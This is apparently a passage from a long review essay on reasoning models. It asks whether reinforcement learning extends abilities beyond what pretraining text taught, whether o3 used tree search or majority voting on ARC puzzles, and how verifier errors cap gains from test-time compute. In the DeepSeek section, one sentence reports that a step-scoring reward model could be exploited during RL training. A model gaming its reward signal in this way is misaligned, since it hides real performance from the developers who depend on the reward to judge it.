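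Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to pretraining, which depends much more on human text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis by one of the researchers behind s1, uses a model to generate additional pretraining data from a fixed amount of human text. The model improves without copying a stronger model already trained to follow instructions. Yang presents this as a small step and still regards today's systems as limited by the finite amount of text people have written.

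## Does reinforcement learning add new ability or draw out what human text already taught?

R1-Zero learned to reason without annotated traces, but DeepSeek has acknowledged that its base model had already seen many reasoning traces in pretraining, including web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had generated. Someone who thinks human data is the limit can therefore drop Chollet's claim about expert labels and still argue that RL may only draw out reasoning that the base model learned from text, most of which people wrote.

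If reinforcement learning (RL) only draws out what human text already taught, it stops helping once it has made the base model's best reasoning reliable, and further progress has to come from better pretraining. The supply of human writing matters much less if RL can build abilities that the text did not contain, as AlphaZero's self-play did for board games.

### The need for a first success

Part of the broader claim follows because RL needs at least one successful attempt at a question. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success (1 − 0.999^16). The table shows how this percentage changes with the success rate and with much larger groups.

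| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 512 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | almost all |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.5% |

Larger groups of attempts are more likely to contain a rare success only because they contain more attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that every attempt tends to fail on the problems that would most extend a model's abilities.

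However, practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on harder ones until it starts to solve some of those too. The dispute is largely about how far this can go.

### The base-model ceiling

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if RL teaches new ways to reason, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even with many attempts. So they gave both models the same large number of attempts and compared their pass@k scores.

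For maths, Yue and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other groups had trained by RL directly from the base models. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The largest k was 128 on most of them and 1,024 on small, hard ones such as AIME. They also tested programming problems and maths problems with diagrams, starting from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

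With one attempt, the RL models scored much higher, in two cases by nearly 30 points on AIME. As the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models caught up, typically at tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

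Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tracked its scores on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in breadth came afterwards. Consistent with this loss of breadth, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

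The result was similar across six RL algorithms, and making the RL model's output more random recovered only a little of the lost breadth. Yue and colleagues suspect that pretraining both makes RL possible and limits it. A model that wrote random text would almost never reach a correct solution, so RL needs the habits learned in pretraining, but those habits also keep the model from trying many unusual approaches.

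By contrast, a model distilled from R1's traces beat its base model at every k, because the traces brought in reasoning from outside. A frontier laboratory has no stronger model to distill from, and NVIDIA reports in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) that surpassing a teacher takes large-scale RL. If Yue and colleagues' ceiling also applied to the largest training runs, it would therefore matter most to frontier laboratories.

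### What repeated attempts can show

Pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess every number equally often, but luck could still inflate a base model's score at large k.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed the AIME questions that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, which left 18, and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven of the hardest questions. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The RL model had sound solutions to four out of six. On the hardest GSM8K questions, the base model had a sound solution to 24 of the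 25 it had answered correctly. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where guesswork almost never gets a program through a full test suite. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny.

Defining what a base model is "able" to solve is harder. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would solve almost any problem. A real test allows a limited number of attempts, so it can't distinguish a solution the model would never write from one it writes once in a million attempts. If RL raised that rate to one in two, most people would say the model had learned something, even though RL had only made an existing possibility more likely.

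Making each step more reliable can also make long tasks feasible. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, completes about one attempt in a million. At 95% per step, it completes 36% of attempts. RL that only made each step more reliable would therefore let a model complete long tasks that it could not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts. A test made of short problems would not show this gain.

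Some benchmarks leave little room to detect new ability. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, within 256 attempts each.

### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they tested were too short to show whether more training would eventually make a model surpass its base model. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, took up that idea. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) report in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL did well on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base models were weak.

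Gains from longer training can level off. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps. With the usual 16 attempts per question, its average maths score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then fell to 62.02. With 512 attempts per question, it reached 62.85 after only 134 further steps, using a comparable total number of attempts. A plateau in one training run is therefore not proof that the model has reached its limit. But the difference between the two runs is less than a point, and average scores don't measure the range of problems a model can solve at large k, so the result does little to settle whether RL can extend that range.

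### Combining skills

A more direct test is to teach a model separate skills without any examples of their combination, then see whether RL can teach it to combine them. Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions f and g without showing them f(g(x)). RL then helped the models learn the combination, and they could use what they had learned in new settings.

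Qu ran a similar experiment on three small models to find out when this works. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem chains two to four operations and uses both kinds. After supervised training on the separate operations, all three models performed each one almost perfectly. But none solved any of the 150 held-out combined problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

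RL left two of the models at zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 47.6% on the first attempt. Qu found in the logs that this model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. Those few successes were evidently enough for RL to build on.

A small number of demonstrations also allowed RL to improve the models that had been stuck. After fine-tuning on 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the held-out problems at the first attempt, and RL raised this to 45.2%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so RL did more than make the model reliable at finding answers it could already reach.

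Other tests on small models suggest which kinds of skill combination are easier to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora use RL to train models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The trained models could handle larger sets and arrangements of operations not seen in training, but they remained unreliable on some deeply nested arrangements. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on individual data-structure operations often improves performance on those operations but does not reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them. Training on the combined tasks also exposes the model to how the skills interact.

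*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained by RL to write programs that simulate bouncing objects could combine simulation skills it had learned separately. But its scores stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, which required a new idea rather than a new combination of old ones.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found something similar for whole strategies. They invented arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting value. They trained one model on examples that always worked forwards, another on examples that always worked backwards, and a third on a mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems before RL.

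When the models were then trained with RL on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model that had seen both methods reached at least 95%. It had learned which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any run, so a model taught one method never worked out the other. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most 1,000 training steps, so it doesn't rule out new strategies emerging with a larger model or longer training.

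### Controlling what the model has read

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Qwen or Llama models read in pretraining, so it is hard to say whether an ability that appears after RL is new. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on computer-generated word problems. In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and RL then used 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right, to rule out lucky guesses.

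On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on harder problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The gains reached 42 points. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce such consistent gains.

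Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier findings. They argue that large models have already read widely about the kinds of problems in ordinary maths and programming benchmarks, so RL can add little there, but that it can add more on synthetic tasks.

A second experiment addressed the human-data question more directly. The models learned to solve problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. For another setting, pretraining included only the simplest two-operation problems, in varying amounts. The models then went through RL on both settings. RL failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when that setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1% of it. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

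The text therefore has to contain the basic operations, but it doesn't need to include the difficult examples. But one per cent of this model's 10 billion pretraining tokens would be about 100 million tokens, and a specialised profession may not have that much published writing on its basic operations.

Adding the missing material shortly before RL, in a stage called mid-training, also helps. Mid-training usually continues next-word prediction on a narrower, better-chosen set of text. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems.

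In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and other material, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to each copy. After only 4 billion tokens, RL could raise the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at this early stage did not improve.

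Direct RL also raised pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning narrows the model's range and that this effect has been wrongly attributed to RL.

That can't be the full explanation, because the maths models in Yue and colleagues' comparison also went straight from pretraining to RL and still lost breadth. Two differences may explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the earlier curves crossed only at higher numbers of attempts. Bansal and colleagues' model also started out much weaker, so it had more room to improve.

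Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems, and Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Quadrupling the size of the model raised its scores but did not increase the gain from RL. Pretraining the model on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning did increase that gain. This result supports the human-text view more than any other from 2026, because the benefit of RL depended on the model's pretraining data.

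Teaching a model what it lacks can also take very little data. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those that a model rarely or never solved. They chose 20, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then ran RL on a suitable range of problems. They did this three times for each of five models, so each model used only 60 solutions, few enough for people to write. Average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions may not account for the whole gain, because the procedure also changed which problems the models practised on.

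The older pattern still appears. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, repeated the comparison for about three dollars and found that pass@1 rose 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop equals one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### One training example, and tests the model remembers

RL can work with very few problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies in which a handful of labelled problems was enough to raise the maths scores of Qwen2.5 models. In one of them, Wang and colleagues trained on a single example. One problem cannot teach a model algebra and geometry, so most of any broad improvement must come from what the model already knew, or from learning to present its answers properly. These results suggest that RL needs very little human-written material of its own but depends heavily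 on the text used in pretraining.

Other researchers had reported that Qwen models improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that the tests were in Qwen's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

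Random rewards can bring out memorised answers because GRPO caps how much a word's probability can change at each step. If the model already gives a word a probability of 85%, a 20% cap would allow a rise to 102%, which is above the maximum, so the cap never stops the increase. It does limit how far the probability can fall. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, so this imbalance tends to make likely words likelier, and for a memorised problem those words lead to the right answer.

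For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model. With correct rewards, Qwen beat the best of 16 attempts by its original version, which suggests that training somewhat extended its skill at single steps. Llama trained with correct rewards did not beat its original version's best of 16.

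Contamination weakens both sides' evidence. It makes RL with little or no real feedback look more powerful than it is. It may also raise a base model's apparent ceiling, because a memorised solution is likely to appear somewhere in 1,000 attempts. Much of Yue and colleagues' evidence comes from Qwen models on older tests, but they found the same crossover with Llama and on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, where memorisation is less likely. The ceiling is probably real for the models they studied, though it may be lower than the maths scores suggest.

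### When each result holds

Qu sorts these cases by what the base model can do before RL starts. If it already produces complete solutions fairly often, RL mainly makes it do so reliably, and the base model can match or beat the trained one if given enough attempts. Familiar maths and programming benchmarks fall into this class for the Qwen and Llama models that most researchers use.

If a model has the separate skills but rarely combines them correctly, RL can extend the range of problems it solves. The training problems must be just beyond its current ability, and some attempts must succeed. More attempts, a graded series of problems or a few dozen worked examples can provide those first successes. As the model improves, problems that were too hard become suitable for training, so the process can repeat.

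If a model lacks the basic skills, RL has almost nothing to reward, so someone has to supply text or demonstrations first. More RL compute is a poor substitute because a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts gets a signal from only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 attempts. The broader human-data claim is therefore strongest for fields that people have written little about. In well-documented fields such as mathematics, these experiments show RL building new combinations from what people wrote. However, they used models of at most 32 billion parameters and training runs far smaller than those of the leading laboratories.

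## Did o3 search at test time?

Chollet's other candidate was test-time search, which, unlike reinforcement learning, happens after training, while the model is answering a question. He thought that o3 solved ARC puzzles by searching, and that its successors could improve by searching more. Whether o3 did search depends partly on what counts as search.

### Three uses of test-time compute

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to generate one longer chain of thought. The model may check a step, notice a mistake and try another approach, all within a single sequence of text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes the weakness of this method: a model that misreads a puzzle at the start can recover only by correcting itself later in the same chain.

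A developer can instead sample many whole chains independently and choose among the finished answers with a vote, a verifier or a model as judge. Extra attempts can't remove correct answers from the pool, but the selection method can still pick a wrong one. If a judge's scores are flawed, a larger pool will contain more wrong answers with high scores, so accuracy may eventually fall.

The most elaborate use is a tree of partial solutions, Knoop's search over steps, in which an evaluator scores each unfinished branch. In Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods to which AlphaZero's search belongs, the system follows a path down the tree, adds a step, estimates how good the result is, and uses that estimate to update every step on the path. A standard rule for choosing the path gives each option this score:

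score = Q + c × √(ln n / m)

Q is the average value the option has produced, n is the number of visits to the point where the system chooses, m is the number of visits to this option, and c sets how much the system explores. For example, option A might have averaged 0.6 over 80 visits and option B 0.5 over 20, so n is 100. If c is 1, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.98. The system tries B next because B's fewer visits raise its score above A's. AlphaZero's version also uses the probability its neural network assigns to each move.

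Tree search can save a lot of compute if the scores are good, but bad scores may lead the system to abandon every path to the right answer. More computation on the remaining paths won't find it.

Chollet used "search" to mean tree search. Making several attempts and choosing one also counts as test-time search in the broad sense, although no attempt builds on the others. A single chain of thought doesn't count, even though *o1 technical primer* describes o1 as doing "implicit search" within one. That is a fair description of a model that tries one idea and then another, but counting it would mean that every reasoning model searches, which would make the question about o3 trivial.

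### The two budgets

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested the model that OpenAI now calls o3-preview. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran it with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024. The last column below shows the reported tokens divided by the number of samples.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
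| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

On the semi-private puzzles, using about 172 times the compute raised o3's score by 11.8 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize reported no results for amounts of compute in between, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the score rose steadily or, say, reached 87% at 100 samples and then stopped rising. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3, so most of the additional work must have happened in parallel.

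o3-preview's training on public ARC puzzles can't easily explain the gap between the two budgets, since the same model produced both scores, but it may have raised both. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare.

ARC Prize has changed its cost figures for the runs more than once, although the token counts have stayed the same. It first used o1's price of $60 per million tokens, which put the six-sample run at about $20 per puzzle and the 1,024-sample run at about $3,400. In March 2025 it switched to the much higher price of o1-pro, so a table in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists the six-sample run at $200. Since December 2025 it has used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which puts the two runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

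One row of the current cost table seems not to have been updated in the last revision. It lists $66,772 for the six-sample run on the public puzzles, or about $600 per million tokens. That is ten times the $6,677 that Willison copied down in December 2024. Willison multiplied the $6,677 by 172 to estimate the undisclosed cost of the larger public run at $1.15 million. Token counts published since then show that the larger run used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one, which implies a cost of about half Willison's estimate at the original price.

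### A tree or a thousand separate attempts

Chollet had inferred that o3 ran a guided search, largely from the amount of computation it used. In the larger semi-private run, o3 generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle, far more than any model could write in one chain. A commenter under the LessWrong post *o3* reasoned the same way and wrote that o3 "definitely" generated a tree of thoughts.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed on the day of the announcement. In *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he estimated from the price that each puzzle had used about 80 million tokens. He agreed that one chain couldn't be that long, but ARC Prize had mentioned 1,024 samples. Dividing by 1,024 gave about 78,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for a single chain, and using the reported token counts instead gave about 55,000. Lambert thought that OpenAI had simply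 run the model 1,024 times and taken the most common answer, and that the only evidence for a tree search was hearsay. The LessWrong commenter later added a correction, citing rumours that agreed with Lambert.

The token counts also support Lambert. On the semi-private puzzles, the average sample was almost exactly as long in the larger run as in the smaller one, as expected if OpenAI repeated the same procedure more often. A tree search that shared early steps between branches and abandoned weak ones would probably have changed the average. In the public runs, however, the average halved, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Equal averages also can't rule out a small search inside each sample.

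Lambert once believed that o1 searched at test time. His first article on the model proposed that a verifier helped it choose each step. A few weeks before o3 appeared, he argued instead in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that all the searching took place during reinforcement learning, and that the finished model writes just one chain of thought.

The main evidence against this view was a graph from OpenAI that showed o1's accuracy rising with test-time compute, which suggested that someone could turn up a search setting. Lambert described how a model without such a setting could produce the same graph if someone collected many answers to each question, grouped them by length, and plotted the accuracy of each group. He was also guessing, but he assumed a simpler system. He had reconsidered his view because of a talk by the computer scientist Sasha Rush. *o1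 tutorial*, the slides from that talk, also assumed that the final system was a single language model that had learned its behaviour without following expert examples.

OpenAI's statements fit Lambert's reading better than Chollet's. The company announced o3 as "powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1", which is in line with McAleese's description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* presents test-time compute as a further addition when the model runs. When it released o3 in April, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and "inference-time reasoning" by another order of magnitude, and that o3 kept improving when allowed to think longer. None of these statements mentions a tree or an evaluator, but none rules them out or explains the 1,024 samples.

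OpenAI had, however, already reported results based on votes. In its launch post for o1, the shaded part of each bar showed the majority vote of 64 samples, according to a caption. Interconnects notes that o3's rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces also came from a vote, over an undisclosed number of attempts. On FrontierMath, o3's 25% score was the top of a two-tone bar whose darker part reached about 7%. OpenAI didn't say what the two shades meant, but the LessWrong post took the darker one to be a single attempt and guessed that the lighter one was a vote. If so, repeated sampling accounted for most of that score.

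ARC Prize partly moved towards the same view. In January 2025 it listed o3-preview's method as "search + sampling" and o1's as "no search", though it presented both labels as speculation. By June it was using o3-preview as its example of running whole chains of thought in parallel and taking a vote, because OpenAI had told the testers to set a number of samples as well as a level of reasoning effort. It still thought that labs might also be using backtracking, votes on individual steps or grader models, but it couldn't tell which systems used which methods.

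Testing the released o3 didn't settle whether o3-preview searched at test time, because the two were different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that the released model could handle images, was fine-tuned for chat, and was not trained directly on ARC puzzles. The released model also had access to less test-time compute than o3-preview. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard.

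ARC Prize found o3's 53% score hard to explain, since models that write a single chain of reasoning had typically levelled off at around 30%. It suggested that o3 might use some advanced form of sampling, but called this speculative. Better training could also have produced the score, because the 30% level was only a pattern in the single-chain models tested up to then, not an inherent limit of using a single chain.

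### What a vote can and cannot do

If o3-preview did choose its answers by vote, that could explain its gain from 1,024 samples. The most common answer wins such a vote, even with less than half the samples, so more samples make the right answer more likely to win if the model tends to give it more often than any single wrong one.

Suppose the right answer to a puzzle appears in 30% of attempts and seven wrong answers appear in 10% each. In 100 attempts, the right answer will appear about 30 times and each wrong one about 10 times, so the right answer will almost always win the vote. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, perhaps because the puzzle is easy to misread in a particular way, that answer will usually win, and more attempts make this more likely. The table shows how often the vote picks the right answer in each case, assuming that attempts are independent, that ties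 are broken at random and that, in the last column, the remaining 30% of answers are all different.

| Attempts | Right answer 30%, seven wrong answers 10% each | Right answer 30%, one wrong answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 47% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99% | 11% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A few votes help slightly even when the most common answer is wrong, because answers that appear only once drop out. With more votes, the most common wrong answer wins.

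The puzzles that o3-preview solved with 1,024 samples but not with 6 probably belonged in the middle column, where the right answer was the most common but six samples were too few to show it. About 9% of the public puzzles stayed unsolved even with 1,024 samples. If a vote chose the answers, a wrong answer was at least as common as the right one on nearly all of those puzzles, and another thousand samples would have solved few of them. A perfect verifier could pick the right answer on some puzzles that a vote gets wrong, but none exists for ARC reasoning written in English.

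### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek tried to build something like the system Chollet described. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, describes unsuccessful attempts to use step-scoring models and Monte Carlo tree search.

The step-scoring models were process reward models, the kind of verifier OpenAI had trained on PRM800K. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from models were not reliable enough, and human labelling would not scale. Like other model judges, the scorer could also be exploited during RL, and then needed retraining. DeepSeek said such a scorer is good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but judged that in large-scale RL the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

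For the tree search, DeepSeek had the model divide its answer into tagged parts, one for each reasoning step. A value model, which estimates how promising an unfinished answer is, guided the search towards solutions to training questions. DeepSeek then trained both the main model and the value model on these solutions and repeated the process, much as in AlphaZero.

The method ran into problems at scale. A chess position allows a few dozen moves, whereas a model can continue a text in far more ways. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The search's quality also depended on the value model, and DeepSeek couldn't train one precise enough to keep improving along with the main model.

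This was mostly a failure of tree search as a training method. DeepSeek wrote that the search could still improve answers at test time when paired with a pre-trained value model, and warned against concluding that these approaches can't work. A company with more compute or a better value model might have succeeded. But DeepSeek reached o1-level results without tree search, which removes one reason to assume that OpenAI needed it.

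Voting, by contrast, worked well for DeepSeek without any added components. On AIME, it helped other models as well as R1-Zero. A vote over 64 attempts raised the score of a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters from 55.5% to 83.3%. GPT-4o gained only about four points, from 9.3% to 13.4%, presumably because its most common answer was seldom right.

### How much of o3's score came from search

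With six samples, o3-preview scored about 41 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 than o1 did at its highest setting. Increasing the samples to 1,024, which made the test so expensive, added fewer than 12 points. Most of the improvement over o1 was therefore already present with six samples.

The six-sample score includes some benefit from choosing among attempts, and ARC Prize didn't publish a score for one sample. DeepSeek's results suggest this benefit could be large. Each o3-preview sample was also about two and a half times as long as an o1 answer, and o3-preview had been trained on ARC puzzles. So we can't credit all 41 points to a better model.

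The released o3 gives a rough check, because it wasn't trained directly on ARC and had less compute available. ARC Prize later got a full set of answers at the high setting, where the model scored 60.8% at about $0.50 per puzzle. o1 scored 35% at $1.31 per puzzle. Prices are a poor guide to token counts, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the released o3 samples more than once internally. Still, a 26-point gain at a lower price is hard to attribute to more search, and it fits OpenAI's statement that the main change was more RL.

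Test-time search did help o3-preview, but probably through a simpler mechanism than Chollet had in mind. Repeated sampling raised its score, and there is no public evidence that it used a guided tree search. The difference affects what extra compute can achieve. A tree search with a good evaluator might lead a model to a solution that it would almost never write in a single attempt. Voting only makes the model give its preferred answer more consistently, so accuracy levels off once every puzzle has a clear winner. After that, only a better model or a better way of choosing among answers can raise it.

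Developers outside the big laboratories have since built explicit search around models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of the 2025 competition. A system with such a loop works on one puzzle at a time and repeatedly improves a program for solving it. This is closer to the program search Chollet had hoped for than anything o3 is known to have done.

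## How much does more test-time compute buy, and what stops it?

The logarithmic pattern that Knoop saw in the scores of o1 and o3 is common. Whether a system writes longer answers, takes votes or keeps sampling until a verifier accepts an answer, accuracy usually rises roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute. Through the middle of its range, the curve follows a simple rule:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

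Here a is the accuracy with one unit of compute, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If a is 20% and b is 30 percentage points, the model scores 50% with 10 units and 80% with 100. The first 30-point gain requires 9 extra units, and the second requires another 90.

The example follows a rule of thumb from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He found about this slope in OpenAI's graph of o1's AIME results, in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on another version of AIME, and in several OpenAI models' scores on ARC-AGI-1. Some models' scores climb more slowly on some benchmarks or level off below 80%. o3-preview, which started near the top of the range, gained only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in samples.

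With repeated sampling, the number of problems solved can grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Given k attempts at each problem, a model will probably solve those on which its success rate is above about 1 in k. Ten times as many attempts lower that threshold to about a tenth of what it was. If a benchmark's problems are spread evenly over success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems. The gains stop when the only problems left are ones the model never solves.

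### From board games to 1.4 million attempts

Researchers measured this kind of curve in board games before reasoning models existed. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He then varied the size of the tree search that saved copies of the models used during play, from 1 position to 512. As the search grew, each copy's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off at a strength that depended on the model.

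*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared two ways of using test-time compute in language models, searching with a verifier that scores individual steps and letting the model adapt its answers to the question. Which worked better depended on how hard the question was. Choosing the method and the amount of compute for each question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N, the standard method of sampling N answers and keeping the one a verifier scores highest.

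The more recent *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* released 1,403,520 sampled attempts. One of its experiments ran 20 model configurations 80 times on each of 120 competition maths problems. The median share of problems solved at least once (pass@k) rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80, or about 13 points for each tenfold increase. But the median share solved on all 80 attempts was only 15%. So on most problems, a typical model gave a mix of right and wrong answers, and a user would have needed some way to tell them apart.

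### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, but only about five of the 500 answers are likely to be right.

Now suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would give the same proportion, because right and wrong acceptances grow together. If p is the model's success rate and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then:

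share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. The table shows the ceiling for several models and verifiers.

| Model's success rate | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

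A verifier that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones, even if it is equally strict on both. A better model raises the limit on what more test-time compute can achieve about as much as a better verifier does. Voting among the accepted answers can also help if the wrong ones differ from each other. Voting works for problems with short answers but is harder to apply to programs or essays.

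In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks that have extended versions with many more tests. They generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task, used the original tests as the verifier, and ran the accepted programs on the extended tests to see which were correct.

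Weaker models' accepted programs failed the extended tests more often. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so even unlimited sampling could not have made them as accurate as GPT-4o.

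Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation ignored the computation each attempt uses. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

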